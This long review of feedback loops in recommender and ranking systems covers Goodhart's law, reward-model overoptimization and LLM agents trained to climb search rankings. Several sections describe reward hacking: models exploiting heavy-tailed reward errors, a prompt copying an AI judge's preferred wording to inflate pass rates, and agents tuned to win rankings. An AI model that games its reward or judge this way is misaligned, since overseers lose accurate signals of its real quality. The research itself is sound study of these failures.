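Whether a real ranker will settle depends on ε, which researchers choose in simulations but seldom measure. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected changes caused by a model's own predictions. They propose a test that assigns predictions to groups of cases in a fixed pattern and periodically swaps them. If a kind of case becomes more or less common depending on the prediction it receives, the predictions are probably the cause. The test worked well on artificial data and on real datasets with simulated feedback, with false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs. Using it on a real platform would mean giving some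 people arbitrary predictions.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a related effect, the influence of a result's position on its clicks, on Google and Bing. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%. The effect on Bing appeared even larger, but the estimate was less precise because participants used Bing less.

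These figures give a lower bound on performative power, the average amount by which a platform can change its users' behavior. *Performative Power* (2022) derives another lower bound from existing data on search advertising, where the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, an increase of 21%. Estimating ε from either bound would also require knowing how much the order of results changes when the model's parameters change. Both bounds also concern searchers, whereas gaming depends on how publishers respond. The Kenyan experiment came closer because it measured how the people being scored responded, but it did not test repeated retraining.

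## How does a recommender drift when it learns from behaviour it caused?

A ranking can drift from its goal even if nobody games it. People can click only on the items the recommender shows them, and the designer retrains the recommender on those clicks. An item that happens to get more exposure early on then looks more popular than it deserves.

### Two identical items

Suppose a site has two equally good videos, A and B, and each starts with one click. The site shows each visitor one video, chosen with probability proportional to its past clicks, and the visitor clicks on it. The first visitor is equally likely to see either video. If that visitor sees A, A then has two of the three clicks, so the next visitor sees A with probability 2/3.

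After two visitors, A has gained both clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has gained both with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. After n visitors, each sequence in which A gains k clicks has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so A gains k clicks with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is the same for every k, so A is equally likely to have gained any number of clicks from 0 to n, and its long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

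Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share settles because each new click changes it less than the last, but where it settles depends on luck. There is a one-in-five chance that one of the two identical videos ends up with more than 90% of the clicks. Retraining can't correct this, because every possible split is performatively stable. A model that predicts A will get 90% of clicks shows A to 90% of visitors, which makes the prediction correct.

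Early luck can also hide a real difference in appeal. Suppose visitors click on A 60% of the times they see it and on B 50%. A's share of clicks eventually approaches 1, far out of proportion to that difference. But the ratio of B's clicks to A's halves only when A's clicks grow 64-fold, so B can stay ahead for a very long time after a lucky start.

### From exposure to new exposure

Real recommenders choose among many items and try to predict each person's taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with 100 users, whose tastes never changed, and ten new items per round. Each round went through the same loop:

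1. The recommender ranked the available items for each user, and the simulation mixed in some new ones.
2. Each user chose one item, weighing its apparent value by its position. The weight was 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth.
3. The system logged the choice.
4. The designer retrained the recommender on all the choices so far.
5. The retrained recommender produced the next round's rankings.

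The distortion enters at the second step. A user who values the first item at 0.4 and the second at 0.6 compares 0.4 with 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34 and picks the first. The log records this choice but not that the item's position decided it. At the fourth step, the recommender treats the choice as evidence that the user prefers the first item.

Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, with recommenders retrained in every round after the tenth. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and subtracted the overlap that perfect recommendations would have produced. With a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the level expected under perfect recommendations. With repeated training, it rose above that level and kept growing for every recommender except one that recommended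 at random. Users got no corresponding gain in value from the extra overlap, and those who got the least value generally had the most extra overlap.

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender and training schedule. The overall pattern held, but the description left open some details that they found were critical for reproducing the results, such as whether a new item could appear again in later rounds.

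*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose tastes also change. A user's interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls a little each time the user sees the item and ignores it. In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Random recommendations also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly.

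That last result follows from the model's assumption that interest reinforces itself, so it isn't evidence that people's interests behave this way. The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. Adding a little random noise to an accurate recommender sped up the drift, because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly. Adding more noise then slowed it. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift for recommenders that explored enough, but not for those that always showed the current favorites.

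### Individual and collective diversity

Several studies have reported a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the group's choices as a whole less varied. Both can happen at once if, for example, ten shoppers each buy a different product and a recommender then persuades all of them to spend half their money on the same bestseller. Each shopper now buys two products instead of one, but a single product accounts for half of all sales.

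In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that the paradox comes largely from looking only at the end of a simulation. They fitted simulated users to real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They then ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them every month. In each run, users took a fixed share of their choices from the recommender: 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%.

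The measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. After the two years, individuals who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly, especially on Last.fm. Collective consumption on Amazon became more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Coffee, the top product in one comparison, sold 36% more at 80% reliance than at 20%, while electrical outlets lost 86% of their sales. The collective coefficient changed much less on Last.fm.

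Over time, however, individual consumption became steadily more uneven at every level of reliance. Greater reliance made consumption more even at the start but didn't stop this trend. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The recommender can't be the only cause, though, because the simulation included users who didn't rely on it at all. Even they choose from a list of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and only 20% unfamiliar ones. The simulation updates that list every month, which creates a feedback loop even without the recommender.

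The individual measure also leaves out items a person has never tried. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most even score possible. If that person then plays eight new artists once each, the coefficient rises to 0.73, which counts as much less diverse even though the person has now heard ten artists instead of two. Some experiments with real users have found that recommendations broaden individual choice, and others have found that they narrow it.

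### Generative recommenders

Older recommenders usually give each item a score and show the highest-scoring ones. A generative recommender instead represents an item as a short series of codes, roughly from broad type to fine detail, and produces the codes one at a time. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two recommenders of each kind on Amazon office products and toys. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every simulated user five items, a language model playing that user picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender.

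They measured the overlap between different users' lists by dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists. Two five-item lists that share one item have an overlap of 0.11.

| Recommender | Kind | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient of exposure, toys (first to last round) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SASRec | Scoring | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
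| Mamba4Rec | Scoring | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products fit this well, but those for toys are mixed. For toys, OneRec had the highest final overlap, and both generative recommenders ended with more concentrated exposure than either scoring recommender. But their exposure was already highly concentrated in the first round, so the feedback loop accounts for only a small part of that concentration.

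A generative recommender can narrow in ways that its item lists don't show. For office products, ten of TIGER's first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The variety of first codes, measured by entropy, fell by 54%, while that of final codes fell by only 13%. TIGER was thus sending most users to a few broad regions of the catalog, although it still varied the products within them.

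### Language models fed their own recommendations

A stronger version of the loop leaves out the user's choice. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested three recommenders that use language models, including one in which the model produces recommendations directly. In each of five periods, they logged every recommended item as if the user had consumed it, then retrained the system. They describe this as a stress test, not a realistic deployment.

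Recall is the share of users' real later choices that a recommender recommended. On film data, the direct recommender's recall fell by up to 6% between the first and last periods. When Park and colleagues replaced half the logged recommendations with items people had consumed, recall rose by 24% instead.

For 86 to 92% of users, the item in their history that received the most attention from the language model, meaning the greatest weight in its calculation, was one the system had earlier recommended and logged as consumed. With half real data, the figure was 45 to 65%. Some of that fall is automatic, because the histories then contained fewer recommended items. The gain in recall is better evidence that real choices can keep the loop tied to what people want.

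None of these simulations involved real people responding to recommendations. Chaney, Jiang and Barlacchi, each with colleagues, used formulas to simulate users' choices. Yang and colleagues used a language model, which had to choose one of the five items even if all were unsuitable. They didn't calibrate its choices against real behavior, and they ran each configuration only once. Such simulations can compare recommenders under the same assumptions, but they can't show how fast or how far a real platform drifts.

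### Creators' side of the loop

On a real platform, creators also watch what gets exposure, and they may make more of it. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor posts that prompted interaction between people, such as comments. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal company documents, that publishers and political parties had told Facebook the change was pushing them toward more divisive posts. The head of the media company BuzzFeed complained that staff felt pressure to make bad content or do poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

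It is reasonable to infer from the documented complaints that the new ranking altered what some creators made, but these reports can't show by how much. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behavior, and there was no comparable group of publishers whose posts Facebook still ranked the old way. Politics was also changing at the same time.

An audit of Twitter gives firmer evidence about a different part of the loop, how the ranker selects from existing posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. Participants judged the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds, shown in random order. The survey that Immorlica and colleagues used compared the same two feeds. The differences below are in standard deviations of the judgments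 of the chronological tweets.

| Judgment | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking selected political tweets that were angrier and that readers said they wanted less. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by readers' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

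The audit compared two feeds at one point in time, so it can't show whether Twitter's ranking had changed what people wrote. If it had, the chronological feed would already contain angrier tweets, and the comparison would understate the ranking's full effect. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram also did not cover the ranking's influence on what creators produce. Those experiments changed the ranking for participants and found no significant effect on political hostility within three months.

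### How to tell loop drift from gaming

An analyst who sees exposure concentrating on a few items can look for the cause by holding one part of the system still.

| Test | If the loop is the cause | If gaming is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze the items and keep retraining | Concentration keeps growing | Growth stops once the ranker has adjusted to past edits |
| Freeze the ranker and let creators edit | Growth largely stops | Edited items keep rising |
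| Show items in random order to some users | The top item loses its advantage in clicks | It may keep its advantage, but readers rate it poorly |

Freezing the items is easy in a simulation. Lucherini and colleagues added creators who adapt to users' responses to their copy of Chaney's model, so they could attribute any difference from the original to those creators. A real platform can't stop everyone from editing, but it can save copies of a sample of items and rank only those copies for a small group of users.

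Freezing the ranker would stop the two-video example from drifting any further. If A had 70% of the clicks at that moment, it would keep getting 70% of new ones. On a real platform, a test that keeps an old ranker for a small share of users has a weakness, because creators will mostly edit for the new ranker everyone else uses.

Showing items at random is the most direct way to measure their appeal. If two videos each attract clicks about half the time, showing each to 1,000 randomly chosen visitors measures its click rate to within about three percentage points. The analyst should examine those clicks separately. Suppose the site instead adds them to the total, shows one visitor in ten a random video, and chooses for the rest in proportion to past clicks. The imbalance between two identical videos then typically halves only when total clicks grow about a thousandfold.

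An analyst can't tell gaming from improvement using clicks alone, so they also need a measure closer to the goal, such as the ratings readers give after finishing the page.

Gaming can also start a loop that continues after the gaming stops. If A's owner buys eight fake clicks, A begins with nine clicks to B's one, and its expected long-run share rises from 50% to 90%. Freezing the items a year later would not remove that lead, and the analyst might blame the loop alone. Random exposure would show that the two videos are equally appealing, but the analyst could discover the purchase only from the early click records.

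## How far does a score drift from its goal as optimization gets stronger?

A shop that shows only the highest-scoring of 100 toasters relies much more on its score than one that removes only the ten worst. Stricter selection is one way to optimize a score harder, and changing the items themselves, as sellers do, is another. Both can weaken the link between score and goal, and the amount of harm depends largely on the kinds of errors in the score.

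### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. He was discussing British monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. The top-ranked toaster is probably good, but its score is probably also too high, because choosing the highest score favors errors that raise the score as well as good toasters.

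Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the score was accurate. Suppose descriptions in the shop's past data ran from 20 to 300 words, and the longer ones were more useful. A ranker fitted to that data might give its highest score to a 3,000-word description, which few shoppers would finish. Extreme values can also have different causes from ordinary ones. If a toaster has 300 reviews, they probably came from real customers, but the seller of one with 50,000 may be buying them.

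In causal Goodhart, the designer acts on something that was only correlated with the goal. If careful manufacturers tend to photograph their toasters on a white background, the background predicts quality. Suppose the shop then whitens the background of every photo. Scores go up, but no toaster gets better and the background no longer predicts quality.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. If the shop favors listings with many answered questions, sellers can post and answer their own questions. Most gaming of rankings is adversarial, but it works through the other mechanisms, for example when a seller pushes a feature to an extreme.

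### The best of 100

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each listing's score is its goal value, meaning how useful it is to shoppers, plus an independent random error. The goal value and the error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414.

The highest of 100 standard normal values is 2.508 on average, half the expected range of 5.015 given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The best score of 100 listings is therefore 1.414 × 2.508 = 3.55 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for dividing this between goal and error:

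expected goal value = score × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error).

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected goal value is half the score, or 1.77. The winner's goal value is well below its score but still well above the average listing's goal value. Searching through 1,000 listings raises the expected score to 4.58 and the expected goal value to 2.29, so the goal value keeps rising, but at half the rate of the score.

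| Listings kept | Average score | Average goal value | Correlation of score and goal among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

The correlation between score and goal falls even as performance on the goal improves. Listings near the top have similar scores, so small differences in score are weak evidence of which listing is best.

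*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. The shop could halve every score to make its forecasts right on average, but the same listing would still come first. Correcting for error can change the order only if some scores have larger errors than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected goal value of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2, so the shop should prefer the second listing.

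### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. The chance of one more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million, so a very high score usually belongs to a good listing with a moderately large positive error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large one falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score usually belongs to an ordinary listing with an enormous error.

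Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The top score is typically around 10 among 100 listings and around 100 among 10,000. The expected goal value is about 0.31 for a listing that scores 10 but only 0.03 for one that scores 100, so picking the top scorer from 10,000 listings instead of 100 loses most of the expected goal value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail, stricter selection eventually returns the goal to its average without selection. If independent errors have a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal can instead rise without limit.

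Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard in AI training. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize it for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

log(new probability / original probability).

Suppose the original model's rewards have the same 1/x² tail, so that one output in a million gets a reward above 1,000. A new model that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the original. If 0.01% of its outputs instead get rewards above a million, the average rises by about 200 and the KL divergence is only 0.002. The increase in reward is ten times as large and the KL penalty is much smaller, although the new model may be no more useful than the original.

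Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, they think errors in practice probably depend on quality, so their favorable theorem, which assumes they don't, may not apply.

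### Weak, strong and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure how far a score drifts from its goal by the correlation between the two among the top-scoring items. They call the effect weak if more optimization does nothing for the goal and strong if it harms the goal. Their rule of thumb for errors with thick tails is that a designer with an overall correlation of 0.9 should not select more strictly than about the top half, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

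Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add the benign case, in which this correlation goes to zero but the goal still rises to its maximum. The best-of-100 example is benign. They call the effect strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. The 1/x² example is weak by their definition, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong because the goal falls as the top scores rise.

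Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. With normal distributions, this makes little difference, and the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does.

The result is much worse in an example where large, heavy-tailed errors fall mainly on bad items, as they might if sellers of bad toasters exaggerate most. The goal value is never below 0 and averages 1. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x, items that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.01. If that chance is 1/x², the average is about 0.0001. The lighter tail does more harm here because large errors are more concentrated on bad items. A designer needs to know both how large the errors are and which items the score overrates.

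### Measuring overoptimization in reward models

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Overoptimization means optimizing the reward model's score past the point where performance on the goal begins to fall. Measuring this is expensive because it requires fresh human judgments at every stage of optimization.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labeled as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model against each one. The gold model's score served as the goal.

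They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

so d is 1.90 for the best of 100 and 2.87 for the best of 10,000. In the toaster example, the same two searches raise the goal by 1.77 and 2.72, almost exactly in proportion to d. If random error were the only problem, the gold score should also have kept rising with the smaller model's score. Instead it rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

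best-of-n: goal = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: goal = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the goal value under best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting level at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

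"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in the true score mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the true score by the same amount, and it also reached a larger KL divergence before the score began to fall. KL divergence is therefore not a reliable way to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

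Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and those scores bent downward less as optimization increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on their training settings.

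This design can't detect errors in the human judgments, since the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not apply to models that can.

### What later studies found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the goal. Another simple curve in d fit about as well.

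*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. This can't hold for every imperfect score, because in the best-of-100 example the goal never falls. Wahi (2026) gives a simpler exception in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it leaves the order unchanged.

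**Data and optimization together.** Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows. They tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, taking the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Plain log M did almost as well (99.0%), but growth in line with √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%) fitted much worse.

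Extra data therefore brings sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The result also suggests that optimization strength, K, should grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies at most about twice as many answers in best-of-n.

**Ensembles.** Several reward models are less likely to all overrate an answer than a single model is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 2 and 1, and another 3, 3 and 3. The mean favors the first answer, 4 to 3, even though one model may have overrated it. The lowest score favors the second, 3 to 1. Uncertainty weighting subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean,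 which also favors the second if the multiple is 0.5.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or weighted the scores by uncertainty. Using the mean score led to overoptimization when they made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization with an ensemble also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members share, and training them on the same data makes shared errors more likely.

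Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one expression,

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. For scores of 9, 2 and 1, it gives 3.42 when β is 10 and 1.79 when β is 1. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its starting point while training it on fixed data can increase reward hacking when it is later trained on its own new outputs.

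**Robust training.** Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designer knows only the correlation r between score and goal under the system's original behavior. They train the system against the worst goal consistent with that correlation. Measured in standard deviations, the goal improves by at least

r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²),

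where s is the rise in the score and χ² measures how far behavior has moved. If r is 0.9 and s is 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 10, the bound is −0.41, so the goal could end up lower than it started. In five simulated environments, this training gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that only penalized changes in behavior. The guarantee doesn't cover behavior that the original system never showed, because the correlation says nothing about it.

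### Three kinds of drift

People often use "Goodhart's law" for three different outcomes, and each takes a different measurement to detect.

| What happens | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| The goal falls | The average goal value of the chosen items, at several strengths of optimization |
| The goal rises more slowly than the score | The gains in score and goal, on a common scale |
| The score stops telling good items from bad, while average quality holds | How often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen items is the better one |

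The goal can fall from its peak and still be above its starting level. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the goal falls between d = 2.5 and d = 5 but stays above its starting level of zero. Wahi treats any such fall as a sign of overoptimization if the score is rising. Liu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when the goal drops below its starting level. A report that a system "hacked its reward" should therefore give the goal's value before optimization, at its peak and at the end.

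If the goal rises more slowly than the score, optimization is still helping, as with the best of 100 toasters. But a designer who watches only the score will overestimate the progress and may not notice when the goal stops rising. Wahi describes a revised prompt that copied the wording an AI judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

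The third outcome can occur without any item getting worse. In the toaster example, the higher-scoring of two random listings is the better one 75% of the time. If every seller then games the ranking with varying success, this adds another independent random error to the scores, with a standard deviation of 2. The toasters don't change, but the higher-scoring listing is now the better one only 63% of the time. Shoppers still lose, because the expected goal value of the best-scoring listing out of 100 falls from 1.77 to 1.02.

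The pairs of scores and goal values have to come from all the listings. Among the top 1% alone, their correlation was only 0.30 before anyone gamed the ranking, so a low correlation there is not evidence of gaming.

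## Can AI agents learn to climb a ranking they cannot see inside?

A website owner who wants a higher rank usually sees the order of the results but not the rule that produced it. The students in Raifer and colleagues' competition were in this position. Unlike them, an AI agent can rewrite a page in seconds at almost no cost. Each student could learn from at most 24 rankings (three queries over eight rounds), while an agent can have a stand-in ranker order thousands of drafts. Many rankers also give higher scores to the kind of text that language models write, so a page may rise just because a model has rephrased it.

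### Prompted models against students

*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes an early bot that competed live against students under a secret ranking rule. The bot replaced one sentence of a document at a time. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), Bardas, Mordo and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4o to raise a document's rank while keeping it very similar to the original. The prompt included examples from past rankings.

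They tried four kinds of example: past winners, pairs of documents with a note of which ranked higher, whole ranked lists, and successive versions of one document with their ranks. Pairs and lists worked best. Winners alone worked worst, probably because a winner by itself doesn't show which features made it win.

Bardas and colleagues first tested the bots on records of old student competitions. They replaced one student's document with the bot's rewrite, kept the other students' next versions, and ranked them all again. They scored each bot by the places it gained as a share of the largest possible move. On records from Raifer and colleagues' competition, the bot that saw pairs scored higher than the sentence-replacing bot (0.345 versus 0.309), but it kept less of the original content.

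They then ran a live competition on 15 new queries, each with two or three students, one bot and one or two documents that never changed. The bots played in the last three rounds, and the students did not know about them. Raters judged whether each document was relevant and whether it was valid, as opposed to keyword-stuffed or useless.

| Competitor | Share of possible places gained | Valid documents | Relevant documents |
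| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot shown pairs | 0.098 | 82% | 80% |
| Students facing it | 0.029 | 93% | 64% |
| Bot shown lists | 0.050 | 91% | 80% |
| Students facing it | −0.013 | 73% | 66% |

The bots gained much less than in the first test, where the students could not react to them. They still did better than the students on rank and relevance, though 15 queries and three rounds are a small sample. The two bots had opposite results for validity.

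### Training on the order of documents

A prompt shows a model a few past rankings, but training can change how the model writes. Mordo and colleagues call their training method reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a document for a search query.
2. The model produces several rewritten versions.
3. The ranker orders them, and the researchers keep only the best and the worst.
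4. Training makes the model more likely to write the best version and less likely to write the worst.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(p(best)/p₀(best)) − log(p(worst)/p₀(worst))]).

Here p is the probability that the model being trained writes a given document, p₀ is the original model's probability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Mordo and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used a weighted variant of this loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the best version and halves that of the worst, the loss falls to 0.626.

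They produced the pairs in two ways. For the static data, the model rewrote its document five times without rivals. For the competitive data, five copies of the model competed for 30 rounds, revising their documents after each ranking, and the pair came from one early round. Both methods gave one pair for each of 450 queries, so the two training sets were the same size.

The trained agent then competed against four models given Bardas and colleagues' prompts. These rivals were either different models or copies of the agent's own model without the training. They played 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries. If all five were equally good, each would win 20% of rounds. The results below are for agents that saw ranked lists.

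| Trained model | Training data | Wins against different models (best rival) | Wins against untrained copies (best rival) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Static | 29% (20%) | 58% (17%) |
| Mistral | Competitive | 60% (11%) | 75% (10%) |
| Gemma | Competitive | 34% (19%) | 54% (15%) |
| Llama | Competitive | 24% (24%) | 59% (14%) |
| Qwen | Competitive | 33% (18%) | 49% (16%) |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training. The last column somewhat overstates the trained agents' performance, because identical rivals split their wins. Against a single untrained copy, the competitively trained Mistral won 72 to 74% of rounds.

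The advantage from static training did not last. Against different models, the statically trained Mistral won 50% of first rounds but only 22% of last rounds, about chance level. The competitively trained Mistral won 68% of first rounds and 66% of last rounds. Prompted rivals improve as they see more rankings, so an agent that has learned only what the ranker favors can lose its lead. Mordo and colleagues conclude that an agent must also learn to respond to adaptive opponents. They compared the two kinds of data only on Mistral.

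### When the ranker is unfamiliar

A publisher can rarely have Google's ranker order thousands of drafts, so it would have to train its agent on a substitute ranker. The agents in the table trained and competed under the same ranker, E5, a neural model that compares the meanings of queries and documents. When Mordo and colleagues tested the best agent under three other rankers, its win rate fell from 60% to between 27% and 29%. It still beat its best rival under all three, but under one of them the difference could easily be due to chance.

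An agent that trained on a different neural ranker, Contriever, did much better under unfamiliar rankers. It won 44% and 50% of rounds under two versions of E5, and 58% under Okapi BM25, an older method that scores documents by matching words. How well secrecy protects a ranker may depend on which stand-in a publisher uses, a choice the ranker's designer cannot control. Two training rankers are too few to establish what makes a good stand-in.

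### What happened to the documents

Three people judged whether each document was relevant, and its score was the number who said yes. In the first round, the trained agents averaged 2.73 and the prompted ones 1.83, so training had improved relevance as well as rank. In the last round against different models, the competitively trained agent averaged 2.80 and a prompted rival 2.77, yet the trained agent still won 66% of the time. Against untrained copies, it won 72% of last rounds with a slightly lower relevance score than its rival (2.23 to 2.30). By this measure, the late wins no longer came from greater relevance, but the measure can't distinguish between two documents that all three judges found relevant.

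Mordo and colleagues also used a language model to check how much of each rewritten document followed from the original. The trained agent stayed closer to the original than the prompted agents did in most rounds. But in a separate one-round test on old student competitions, the trained agent scored only 0.41 for faithfulness, compared with 0.35 for untrained Mistral and 0.79 for the students.

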